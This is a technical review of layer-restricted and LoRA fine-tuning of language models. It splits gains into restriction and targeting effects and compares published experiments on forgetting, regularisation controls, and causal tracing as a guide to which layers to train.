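Freezing most of a network can reduce overfitting and forgetting, no matter which layers remain trainable. A model with fewer trainable parameters has fewer ways to fit accidental details of its training examples, and training can't overwrite frozen weights that earlier abilities depend on.

Freezing 24 layers may not reduce forgetting, though, because it limits how many weights change but not how much the other eight layers change. Frozen layers also take their input from the trained layers below them, so a large change in one layer can disrupt many others. Freezing layers can therefore make forgetting worse, and in one of the experiments below it often did.

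### Splitting the gain in two

For any score $S$, the gap between the targeted arm and full fine-tuning is the sum of two differences:

$$S_{\text{targeted}} - S_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{full}})}_{\text{restriction effect}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{targeted}} - S_{\text{random}})}_{\text{targeting effect}}$$

$S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score over several random subsets of the same size as the targeted one. If the targeted arm uses LoRA, full-depth LoRA replaces full fine-tuning. In the running example, with scores of 74, 71 and 70, the restriction effect is one point (71 − 70) and the targeting effect is three (74 − 71).

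The equation always holds, because the random score cancels out. For the same reason, an error in the random score moves the two effects in opposite directions. If an unlucky draw makes it half a point too low, the restriction effect is half a point too small and the targeting effect half a point too large. The effects can also have opposite signs, so reporting both in points is better than reporting them as shares of the gain.

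Without a control that trains a random subset of components, a paper can report only the combined effect of targeting and regularisation. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) describes a method that trains selected attention heads on a selected tenth of the data. Full fine-tuning on the same tenth lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 74.23 to 56.34, and the method caused much less forgetting than either full fine-tuning or LoRA. This supports the paper's conclusion that adapting few heads preserves earlier abilities. Showing that the choice of heads contributed would require a comparison with training the same number of randomly chosen heads.

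### The theory of sparse fine-tuning as regularisation

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a restriction effect. They study training that changes at most a share $p$ of the parameters. A mask $M$ marks the trainable ones, and $\theta^0$ is the original model. Freezing the rest means minimising the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ under the condition

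$$\lVert (I-M)(\theta-\theta^0)\rVert^2 = 0,$$

where the left side is the squared distance that the untrained parameters have moved. Fu and colleagues compare this with a softer problem, in which those parameters may move but pay a penalty:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lVert (I-M)(\theta-\theta^0)\rVert^2\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\theta\,:\,\text{rest frozen}} \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

The inequality holds because the frozen solution is also allowed in the softer problem, where its penalty is zero. In this sense, freezing is a strict form of penalty on change. The inequality compares only the lowest values the two problems can reach, so it doesn't show that the resulting models behave alike.

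The main theorem is about stability. Suppose a researcher trains on $n$ examples, removes one, trains again, and measures how much the loss on the removed example changes. On average, the change is at most

$$\frac{2\rho^2}{(\Lambda_{\min} + 2(1-p))\,n}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change as the parameters change, and $\Lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature of the training loss at the solution. Training a smaller share of the parameters lowers the bound. A second theorem turns this into a bound on the error on new data, which holds with probability $1-\delta$ for some constant $C$:

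$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C^2 + \dfrac{24C\rho^2}{\Lambda_{\min}+2(1-p)}}{2n\delta}}.$$

The square root shrinks as $p$ falls, but the training error rises once too few parameters remain to learn the task. Fu and colleagues therefore expect the test error to fall and then rise as $p$ gets smaller. Both bounds depend on how many parameters training changes, not on which ones, so they are the same for the traced eight layers as for any eight others of the same size.

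The theorems assume that training reaches a minimum of the loss, that the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction there, and that removing one example moves the solution only slightly. They also rely on an average over masks. If every parameter has the same chance $p$ of being trainable, the average penalty is $(1-p)\lVert\theta-\theta^0\rVert^2$. This is an ordinary penalty on all parameters, and it explains the $1-p$ in the bounds. Fu and colleagues apply the theory to every way of choosing parameters, but an attribution method picks one particular mask, and the average may describe that mask poorly.

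The bound is also a poor guide to how large the effect should be. If $\Lambda_{\min}$ is zero, it equals $1.33\rho^2/n$ for training a quarter of the parameters and $1.01\rho^2/n$ for training half a per cent, and it gives no guarantee for full fine-tuning. These figures assume a penalty weight of 1, but the inequality above holds for any positive weight. The theory also covers only overfitting on the new task, not forgetting.

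Fu and colleagues' own experiment shows almost no restriction effect. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on seven language-understanding tasks and trained 0.5 per cent of the weights in the restricted arms. Their selection method, the Second-order Approximation Method (SAM), picks the weights with the largest squared gradients on the task. They ran each arm with ten seeds, then repeated the experiment on ten training sets, each missing a random tenth of the examples.

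| | Ten seeds | Ten reduced training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 74.78 | 74.81 |
| Random weights | 74.55 | 74.83 |
| Weights selected by SAM | 77.12 | 76.40 |
| Restriction effect | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| Targeting effect | +2.57 | +1.57 |

Fu and colleagues' averages don't support their claims that even the random arm beat full fine-tuning and that sparsity itself therefore improves performance. With ten seeds, the random arm led on three of the seven tasks and trailed on four. It trailed by 3.3 points on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The claim about stability has slightly better support, since the standard deviation over the reduced training sets was 2.38 for random weights and 2.83 for full fine-tuning.

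SAM's gain over full fine-tuning thus seems to come from targeting. But Ploner and Akbik found no advantage over random weights when they selected weights by the same kind of score in the same model and tuned the learning rate of every arm. Fu and colleagues describe tuning one of SAM's settings on development data, but they don't describe a separate learning-rate search for each arm. The two studies also used different tasks and budgets, so the learning rate is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

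### Retention after training random weights

Ploner and Akbik also measured how much fine-tuning had reduced RoBERTa's ability at its pre-training task, masked-language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words in a text. After fine-tuning a model on one of the four tasks, they froze the network, trained a new two-layer output block to predict hidden words in Wikipedia text, and compared its accuracy with that of a block trained the same way on the original model. They trained a new block so that a simple rotation or rescaling of the network's vectors wouldn't count as lost ability.

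The original model predicted about 44 per cent of the hidden words correctly. The table shows averages over four tasks and five seeds.

| Arm | Target score, compared with full fine-tuning | Change in hidden-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | −0.0584 |
| Full, L2 penalty of 0.01 | −0.0025 | −0.0431 |
| Full, L2 penalty of 0.1 | −0.0028 | −0.0293 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | −0.0077 | −0.0742 |
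| Largest changes | −0.0119 | −0.0613 |
| Random subset | −0.0133 | −0.0675 |
| Largest task gradients | −0.0150 | −0.1162 |
| Biases only | −0.0159 | −0.1202 |

Training the weights with the largest task gradients lost 0.0578 more than full fine-tuning. The restriction effect was −0.0675 + 0.0584 = −0.0091, and the targeting effect was −0.1162 + 0.0675 = −0.0487, so about five sixths of the extra loss came from how the weights were selected. The restriction effect is small, and the confidence intervals of the random arm and full fine-tuning overlap.

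For the largest-changes arm, the restriction effect is again −0.0091, but the targeting effect is +0.0062. Selecting by past movement gave slightly better retention than random selection, while selecting by gradient gave much worse retention.

*Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) suggests why selecting weights by gradient can be harmful. Weights with large gradients on the new task may encode concepts that earlier abilities also use, so changing them damages both. This explanation fits another of Ploner and Akbik's arms, which trained the weights with the largest gradients on general text and lost 0.1469, more than any other arm.

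The averages hide large differences between tasks, which appear when the same calculation uses the accuracies for each task:

| Fine-tuning task | Restriction effect | Targeting effect (largest task gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (names) | −0.0002 | −0.0471 |
| QNLI (answers in passages) | −0.0250 | −0.0356 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | −0.0563 | +0.0217 |
| TREC-6 (question types) | +0.0466 | −0.1354 |

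Restriction preserved ability after training on TREC-6 but damaged it after training on SST-2, so the average effect is close to zero. On SST-2, the random arm forgot more than the largest-gradient arm. A restriction effect measured on one task may not hold on another.

The learning rate may account for some of these differences. Ploner and Akbik chose each arm's rate by its target score alone, and the random arm's rates were much higher than the largest-gradient arm's. The choice of measure also matters, because the damage to word prediction did little to hinder later training. When they then fully fine-tuned each model on a second task, its score was only 0.0054 below a fresh model's after random selection, 0.0046 below after largest-gradient selection and 0.0020 below after full fine-tuning.

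In the same runs, the training score exceeded the test score by 4.0 points for full fine-tuning, 2.5 for random weights and 0.8 for the largest-gradient weights, but full fine-tuning had the best test score. The restricted arms had smaller gaps because they fitted the training data less well, so the smaller gaps are not evidence that restriction helped.

The L2 arms trained every weight but added a penalty for changing them. With a penalty of 0.1, the model lost half as much word-prediction accuracy as under ordinary full fine-tuning and scored only 0.28 points lower on the target tasks. This arm beat every restricted arm on both outcomes. Raising the penalty to 1 lowered the SST-2 score by another 0.1 points and improved retention by about one point, while on QNLI it lowered the score by 1.1 points and improved retention by only 0.4. A paper that credits attribution with better retention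 should therefore include a penalty arm and try several strengths.

These arms trained only about a thousandth of the weights. Ploner and Akbik suspect that so few weights must change drastically to learn a task, which would be less of a problem at larger budgets. Restriction did better in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025). Its random mask, matched to the smallest budget of the paper's own method, left earlier abilities intact or slightly improved while the model learned a text version of a digit-recognition task. The paper notes that the improvements may be variation between runs.

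### Controls that regularise without choosing layers

A random subset shows what restriction does. Other controls show whether a simpler kind of regularisation would do the same job in the full-depth arm:

- *Penalty towards the starting weights.* The researcher adds $\mu\lVert\theta-\theta^0\rVert^2$ to the loss and tries several values of $\mu$. For LoRA, the penalty should apply to $(\alpha/r)BA$, which is the actual change in the weights.
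- *Lower learning rate.* The learning-rate sweep already supplies these runs, provided the researcher measures retention at every rate.
- *Early stopping.* The researcher saves checkpoints during training and scores each one on the target task and on earlier abilities.
- *Fewer steps.* This needs a new run, because most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and a checkpoint from the middle of a long run hasn't gone through that phase.
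- *Interpolation with the original weights.* After training, the researcher evaluates $\theta^0 + c(\theta-\theta^0)$ for several values of $c$ between 0 and 1. In LoRA, this only means multiplying $\alpha$ by $c$, and it requires no further training.

A simple model shows how these controls differ from freezing. Suppose the loss for one parameter is $\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where $\theta^*$ is its best value for the new task and $h$ is the curvature. A penalty of $\tfrac12\mu(\theta-\theta^0)^2$ lets the parameter travel a fraction $h/(h+\mu)$ of the way from $\theta^0$ to $\theta^*$. Gradient descent that stops after $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ covers a fraction $1-(1-\eta h)^t$. With invented values, the distances are:

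| Control | Sensitive parameter ($h=10$) | Insensitive parameter ($h=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $\mu=1$ | 91% | 9% |
| 20 steps at $\eta=0.05$ | over 99% | 10% |
| 20 steps at $\eta=0.025$ | over 99% | 5% |
| Interpolation, $c=0.5$ | 50% | 50% |
| Random freezing | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% |

With an L2 penalty, early stopping or a low learning rate, the sensitive parameter can still move to fit the task, while the insensitive one, whose movement would hardly have improved the target score, is held back. Random freezing selects parameters without regard to sensitivity. The penalty's selectivity may be why Ploner and Akbik's L2 arms kept so much with so little loss in target score. Early stopping and low learning rates are less selective with Adam, because it moves both parameters at similar speeds.

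Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how much the learning rate and batch size can affect retention of earlier abilities in full fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks and measured nine earlier abilities, including coding, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts. On a tool-use task, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower than a more aggressive run but retained 9.27 points more. On chemistry questions, the settings chosen for target score alone scored 2.2 points higher on the target than those chosen for the sum of target and retention scores, but retained 7.1 points less.

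If a targeted method had been compared with the aggressive tool-use run, it could have appeared to prevent severe forgetting, even though a different setting would have prevented most of it. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for low-rank fine-tuning, so a study that uses LoRA has to test it.

Two of their observations limit what the other controls can do. In one aggressive run, forgetting began early in training, so they conclude that fewer epochs would not have prevented it. They also measured how far the weights moved, using three kinds of distance, and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot badly and runs that didn't. Two arms with equal weight movement can therefore forget by very different amounts, so a penalty on movement has to be judged by measured retention.

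### Comparing retention at equal target gain

A model can retain its earlier abilities simply because it learned little from fine-tuning. If an attribution method happened to choose layers that barely affect the output, the targeted arm would keep more earlier ability than the random arm but learn less of the task. Comparing one run from each arm can't distinguish this from a real advantage of targeting.

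A trade-off curve can separate the effect of targeting from the effect of regularisation. The researcher trains each arm at several learning rates or penalty strengths, plots retention against the target score, and drops any run that another run of the same arm beats on both measures. The researcher then joins each arm's neighbouring points with straight lines and compares the arms at the same target score.

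The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives target accuracy, then accuracy on earlier tasks, where the original model scored 60.

| Learning rate | Full fine-tuning | Random eight layers | Traced eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68, 58 | 66, 59 | 68, 59 |
| Middle | 72, 55 | 70, 57 | 72, 57 |
| High | 74, 47 | 73, 52 | 75, 53 |

If each arm runs at the learning rate that gives its best target accuracy, retention is 47 for full fine-tuning, 52 for random layers and 53 for the traced layers. The restriction effect is then five points and the targeting effect only one, so nearly all of the traced layers' gain in retention seems to come from freezing the other layers.

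At a target accuracy of 72, full fine-tuning retains 55 and the traced layers retain 57. For the random layers, 72 falls two thirds of the way from their middle point to their high point, where retention is 57 − ⅔ × 5 = 53.7. This makes the restriction effect −1.3 and the targeting effect +3.3, compared with +0.5 and +1.0 at a target accuracy of 70. The paper should therefore give the decomposition at more than one target score, or show the whole curves.

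Joshi and colleagues use a related rule. They set an acceptable loss of earlier ability and pick the run with the largest target gain within that limit. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy that sees the demonstration. On bar-exam questions, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points whether the permitted loss was two points or three. Self-distillation gained 8.6 points under the two-point limit and 18.5 under the three-point limit, so raising the limit by one point widened the gap between the methods from 1.3 points to 11.2.

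*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) applies the curve method to a model with a large table of memory entries, of which it trains only a few. The paper varied the learning rate for full fine-tuning; the rank, $\alpha$ and adapted matrices for LoRA; and the number of trained entries and learning rate for its own method. Its method learned more and forgot less than the other two. The paper also compared two rules for choosing which entries to train. Its own rule favours entries that the new data uses often, but discounts those in common use elsewhere. Choosing entries only by how often the new data used them gave similar learning but more forgetting. Both rules chose the same number of entries, so the difference must come from which entries were chosen, though the control was another ranking rule and not a random draw.

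Measuring retention for every run takes a lot of compute, but a few abilities may be enough to choose settings. On one task, Joshi and colleagues found that three of their nine abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and harmful-prompt refusal) led to the same choices as the full set, and the same three also worked for the other two tasks. The final comparison should still use a broad set. Most of the forgetting in their experiments appeared when models had to write an answer, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.

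As in the learning-rate sweep, the best points on a curve are partly lucky, so the researcher should train them again with new seeds.

### Selected layers against penalties and random layers

Pang and colleagues selected the layers whose input and output had a cosine similarity below 0.85. They compared this selection with random layers and with two penalties, L2-SP and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which they applied to LoRA in all layers. L2-SP penalises all movement away from the starting weights equally. EWC penalises it more for parameters that matter to earlier tasks.

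The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Each cell shows mathematics first and commonsense questions, the measure of retention, second.

| Model | LoRA, all layers | With L2-SP | With EWC | LoRA, random layers | LoRA, selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.8, 25.8 | 46.2, 29.8 | 51.9, 27.5 | 51.4, 27.1 | 52.2, 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8, 43.8 | 65.2, 52.5 | 65.2, 50.9 | 65.3, 56.7 | 66.9, 58.1 |
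| Llama-3-8B | 64.0, 25.4 | 63.6, 28.9 | 62.5, 29.1 | 64.3, 29.1 | 64.8, 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.4, 37.0 | 55.0, 41.5 | 55.1, 39.9 | 55.7, 38.5 | 56.2, 46.2 |

For retention, the two effects are:

| Model | Restriction effect | Targeting effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.3 | +4.7 | +6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +12.9 | +1.4 | +14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | +3.7 | +5.7 | +9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.5 | +7.7 | +9.2 |

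On average, restriction and targeting each contributed about 4.9 points. The largest total gain was on Llama-3.2-3B, where the choice of layers contributed least. For mathematics, restriction made almost no difference (−0.1 points on average), and targeting added 0.9.

The selected layers beat both penalties on both outcomes in all four models, which is good evidence that they do more than limit drift. But Pang and colleagues report only one result for each penalty and model, so the penalties may have been too strong or too weak. On Llama-3.2-1B, L2-SP lowered the mathematics score by 5.6 points, and a weaker penalty might have kept most of the retention with a smaller drop.

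The paper reports no comparisons with lower learning rates, early stopping, shorter runs or interpolation. All LoRA arms used the same rank, so adapting fewer layers also meant training fewer parameters, and the results don't separate the two. Another experiment suggests that the full-depth baseline had room to improve. On Llama-3.2-3B, PiSSA, which changes LoRA's starting values, scored 66.2 on mathematics and 59.0 on commonsense when applied to all layers, against 66.9 and 58.1 for LoRA in selected layers. Changing the starting values thus improved retention by about as much as selecting layers did. Selecting layers for PiSSA raised its scores further, to 67.6 and 64.7, but without a random-layer arm we can't tell how much of this gain came from targeting and how much from regularisation.

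The retention measure is also questionable. After mathematics training with full-depth LoRA, Llama-3-8B scored 18.5 per cent on Social IQA, which has three options per question, so guessing would give about 33. A model scores that far below chance mainly when it stops giving answers in the expected form. Training the same model on code with full-depth LoRA raised its commonsense average from 32.0 to 61.7, which is hard to explain as new commonsense knowledge. Some of the retention gains may therefore reflect a preserved answer format rather than preserved knowledge. Scoring the probability the model assigns to each option, instead of the text it writes, would help to distinguish the two.

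On code, training only the selected layers retained 1.2 to 6.2 points more than full-depth LoRA, but Pang and colleagues report results for random layers only on mathematics. The code results therefore support the method as a whole but can't show how much the choice of layers contributed.

### If the gain comes from regularisation

A practitioner can reasonably reply that a model that forgets less is better, even if regularisation is the reason. This reply defends the claim that training only selected layers gives a higher score, provided the comparison with full-depth training was fair. It can also support the claim that such training takes less memory and time. Training only the layers selected by Pang and colleagues reduced peak memory by 4 to 14 per cent and training time by 10 to 30 per cent compared with full-depth LoRA.

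A gain from regularisation doesn't show that the attribution found the right place to train. Zuo and colleagues credit their gains to both implicit regularisation and the causal signal in their layer scores, so the more of a gain regularisation explains, the less the causal signal can explain. If random layers retain as much as traced ones at the same target score, practitioners can train any eight layers without tracing.

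A claim that training only some layers gives a higher score also requires comparison with other regularisers. If training all layers with a penalty or a lower learning rate reaches the same point on the trade-off curve, restricting the layers gives no score advantage, and the case for it depends on memory and training time.

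## Chosen layers against other layers: what the experiments found

If attribution finds good layers to train, changing the layers it ranks highly should work better than changing other layers. The earliest careful test of this prediction used edits to single facts, which are quick enough to repeat at many layers.

### Tracing scores and edits to single facts

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing with editing on each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and scored the middle layer by the share of the lost probability that this recovered. They then edited the model to give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, and repeated the edit at nine layers between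 the first and the last.

They measured success mainly by the rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. A score of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means it succeeded completely. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to change at a layer where its tracing score is high.

One of their editing methods was ROME, developed by Meng and colleagues, which makes a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix. The correlation between tracing score and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

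Hase and colleagues also tested constrained fine-tuning, which trains one MLP layer or five neighbouring layers with Adam but limits how much each weight can change. For each method, they fitted regressions that predicted the rewrite score from the edited layer, the tracing score, or both. The table gives the percentage of variance that each regression explained.

| Goal | Method | Layer | Tracing score | Both |
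|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the fact | ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Replace the fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6 | 6.2 | 75.8 |
| Replace the fact | Fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5 | 5.5 | 77.7 |
| Erase the fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Strengthen the fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 38.3 | 1.4 | 39.3 |
| Recall the fact from a noisy prompt | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4 | 10.0 | 66.6 |

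The ROME result is less informative than it looks because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within layers for tracing to explain. Fine-tuning is a better test because the choice of layer left 24.4 per cent of the variance unexplained. Adding the tracing score reduced that only to 24.2 per cent.

Tracing was most useful on the task in the last row, where it explained about 9 per cent of the variance not explained by the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues designed this task to resemble causal tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even on this task, they found it better to ignore the tracing scores and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

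The result held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset and for scores based on zeroing activations. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing scores were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should have been most informative. However, the choice of layer mattered mainly for the rewrite score. For single-layer fine-tuning tested on reworded prompts, it explained only 6.1 per cent of the variance, and tracing explained a further 0.2 percentage points.

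Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing doesn't indicate which layer to edit, but not that it is wrong about where the model carries a fact. In their view, these are different questions, because information builds up over many layers and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They credit tracing with showing the importance of the last token of the subject, which ROME uses. They also think interpretability will probably help with editing eventually.

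Their regressions include the layer as a variable, which removes all average differences between layers. They therefore test only whether tracing helps to choose a different layer for each fact. Most interpretability-guided fine-tuning methods instead average the scores over many prompts and choose one set of layers for the whole task. An averaged tracing map could still identify a good region, and ROME does work well in the region that Meng and colleagues chose this way.

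The researchers also tuned the limit on weight movement at layer 6 and used it at every layer, which may have made the other layers look worse. This could inflate the share of variance that the edited layer explains, but it is unlikely to hide a strong relationship between tracing and editing among facts edited at the same layer. A larger concern is that changing one fact differs from learning a task from thousands of examples, and Hase and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions beyond the setting they tested.

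A later paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the opposite inference, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. It adapted alignment techniques to find the best possible edit at a given place in the network. In one example, the edits seemed to be strong evidence for a location even though the localisation had clearly failed. A good result from training traced layers is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located there, unless the same training works less well on other layers.

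### Earlier evidence from training part of a network

Yoonho Lee, Annie Chen and colleagues, in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapted image classifiers to new conditions by training one block of layers at a time. Training only the best block often matched or beat full fine-tuning, and which block was best depended on what had changed. Early blocks worked best for blurred or noisy images, while the last layers worked best for changes in how images map to labels. This is evidence that the choice of layers matters, but the researchers found the best block by training each candidate, a step that attribution is meant to make unnecessary.

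In *LISA* (2024), Rui Pan and colleagues always trained the embedding and output layers, along with a small random set of the layers in between, redrawn every few steps. They reported better results than LoRA at similar memory use, and sometimes better than full fine-tuning.

LISA shows that a method can freeze most layers at any given moment and still do well without ranking the layers. But its draws cover much of the network over a long run, so it isn't equivalent to training one fixed random set of eight layers, which might do much worse.

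### Five kinds of learning at different depths

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested how the best place to train depends on what the model has to learn. They wrote 25 items for each of five kinds of learning:

- *Lexical binding:* a new word for a familiar thing, such as "daxel" for a bird.
- *Factual association:* an invented fact, such as the capital of a fictional country.
- *Behavioural policy:* a rule about when to act, such as asking for a recipient if an email request doesn't name one.
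- *Causal mapping:* a cause and its effect, such as a valve that starts the cooling and lowers the temperature.
- *Procedural reasoning:* a sequence of required steps, such as setup, activation and verification before a device is ready.

The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B with eight or ten examples per item of new knowledge and measured three outcomes. Acquisition is accuracy on direct and reworded questions. Transfer is accuracy when the model has to use the item in a new context. Boundedness is accuracy on similar-looking cases where the new knowledge doesn't apply.

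One arm used rank-8 LoRA in all 32 layers, and each of the others used it in a block of eight early, middle or late layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati then matched the budgets in both directions, as described earlier. The table shows the main gaps in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals for the unmatched experiment.

| Kind of learning and outcome | Comparison | Equal rank (interval) | Larger budget | Smaller budget |
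|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, acquisition | Early minus late | 20.9 (17.2 to 23.6) | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Words, transfer | Full minus early | 44.3 (37.3 to 48.0) | 25.3 | −11.3 |
| Words, boundedness | Early minus full | 28.3 (25.0 to 30.7) | 15.4 | −4.7 |
| Facts, transfer | Late minus early | 42.7 (35.3 to 47.3) | 43.5 | 48.7 |
| Facts, transfer | Full minus late | 18.9 (16.7 to 22.0) | 20.5 | 20.9 |
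| Facts, boundedness | Late minus full | 23.8 (22.0 to 25.3) | 22.9 | 16.4 |
| Policy, acquisition | Late minus middle | 5.1 (0.8 to 10.4) | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Policy, boundedness | Middle minus late | 21.6 (15.3 to 26.7) | 23.8 | 24.9 |
| Causes, transfer | Middle minus early | 12.9 (2.0 to 22.0) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Causes, transfer | Full minus middle | 12.2 (2.0 to 17.3) | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Procedures, transfer | Middle minus early | 28.7 (23.3 to 34.0) | 16.5 | 22.2 |
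| Procedures, transfer | Full minus middle | 6.2 (−1.3 to 17.3) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

For facts, late layers beat early ones on transfer by more than 40 points at every budget, so location mattered. But full-depth LoRA beat late layers by about 20 points, even with the same number of trainable parameters. Raising the rank in the late layers from 8 to 32 only changed their transfer score from 63.1 to 62.4 per cent, so the gap wasn't due to a lack of parameters. If the experiment had compared only blocks of layers, late layers could have looked like the right place to teach facts.

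Training only the late layers gave better boundedness than full-depth LoRA, 57.1 against 33.3 per cent, but the model also learned much less, with acquisition at 52.1 per cent against 89.6. Before it had learned any of the invented facts, the model scored 99.3 per cent on the cases where they didn't apply. Part of the late layers' advantage may therefore come from weaker learning, and only a comparison at equal acquisition could show how much.

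For new words, early layers kept their advantage over late ones under both budget matches. The differences between early layers and full depth did not hold up, and at the smaller budget the gaps in boundedness and transfer both reversed.

Some of these changes are probably noise. The smaller-budget comparison apparently repeats the original eight-layer arms, since both use rank 8, but the scores differ. The early layers' transfer score for new words rose from 40.6 per cent in the main experiment to 64.2 per cent in the repeat, while their boundedness for procedures fell from 44.0 to 11.1.

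The intervals understate this uncertainty because they come from only three seeds. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing from the observed results with replacement. With three differences, 1 in 27 samples (3.7 per cent) contains only the lowest one. That is more than the 2.5 per cent that a standard 95 per cent interval leaves out at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest difference to the highest. For three independent runs, such a range contains the true median only 75 per cent of the time.

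We can recover the three differences from the mean and the ends of the interval. An interval based on them and the t distribution, which allows for the small sample, runs from about 27 to 59 points for the late layers' advantage over early ones on facts, and from −12 to 38 for the middle layers' advantage on causes. The first result is secure on this model, but the second could be noise, especially as that advantage fell to 2.7 points in both matched comparisons. Ramnauth and Scassellati treat their p-values as descriptive because they used few seeds.

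They repeated one main contrast for each kind of learning on four more models:

| Contrast | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words: early minus late, acquisition | 20.8 | 17.9 | 12.9 | 5.2 | −47.7 |
| Facts: late minus early, transfer | 48.7 | 39.8 | 7.8 | 63.3 | 37.8 |
| Policy: middle minus late, boundedness | 23.3 | 25.1 | 10.0 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Causes: middle minus early, transfer | 2.7 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
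| Procedures: middle minus early, transfer | 19.1 | 24.2 | 1.3 | 32.4 | 21.8 |

Three contrasts had the same direction in all five models. The researchers first measured these gaps in Llama, so only the other four models are new. A single contrast would match Llama's direction in all four by chance one time in 16, compared with one in 32 if all five models were new.

The best location also depended strongly on the model. Across all the profiles, the choice of model accounted for 34.2 per cent of the variation and the kind of learning for 25.0 per cent. On Qwen, late layers scored 47.7 points higher than early ones for new words, so anyone who copied the Llama recommendation would have chosen much worse layers.

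Some of this variation may come from the number of training examples, which the researchers chose using Llama and didn't adjust for the other models. With full-depth LoRA, Gemma reached only 16.0 per cent transfer on causes, but this rose to 57.3 per cent with more examples.

Ramnauth and Scassellati predicted the best blocks from earlier findings about what different depths represent, and then trained all three. Their study is good evidence that location matters, but because no arm used attribution, it can't show that an attribution method would find the best location. To test that, a researcher could trace each kind of behaviour before training and check whether the highest-scoring block is also the one that trains best.

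For facts, there is some reason to expect that the layers identified by tracing won't be the best ones to fine-tune. Meng and colleagues' tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers, but in Llama the late block's transfer score was 27.8 points higher than the middle block's. The two results don't contradict each other, because Meng and colleagues traced known facts in a different model, while this experiment taught new ones. Still, a researcher who used the earlier tracing results to place LoRA in this experiment would probably have chosen a worse block.

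The study also includes no random layer subsets and reports no search over learning rates. Random subsets would be especially informative for facts. If full depth works best because it reaches many parts of the network, eight scattered layers might do better than any block of eight adjacent layers, including the late block.

### Selecting layers after training

Researchers can also use attribution after training to choose which layers keep the update. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-IT on 3,865 number-theory problems. They subtracted the original weights from the trained ones to get a task vector, multiplied it by a scale, and added the result to selected layers of the original model. This is the interpolation control from the previous section, applied to only some layers.

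They scored the layers with sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of many learned features. For each feature, they divided its average activation on number theory by its average activation on other subjects. A layer's score was the highest ratio among its 16,384 features. Fourteen layers scored at least 4.

The original model solved 29.6 per cent of the number-theory problems. Adding the task vector to all layers raised this to 30.0 per cent, and adding it to the 14 selected layers raised it to 39.4 per cent. Lei and colleagues compared six ways of selecting layers. In the table, z is the gain over the original model divided by its standard error, and values above 1.96 count as significant.

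| Selected layers | Number | Best scale | z, number theory | Subjects improved, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 4 | 14 | 0.80 | 3.41 | 5 |
| The same set without layers 30–32 | 11 | 1.00 | 3.22 | 6 |
| Middle layers, 17–27 | 11 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 3 |
| Score of at least 3.5 | 17 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 6 |
| Wider set with some low-scoring layers | 16 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 6 |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0 |

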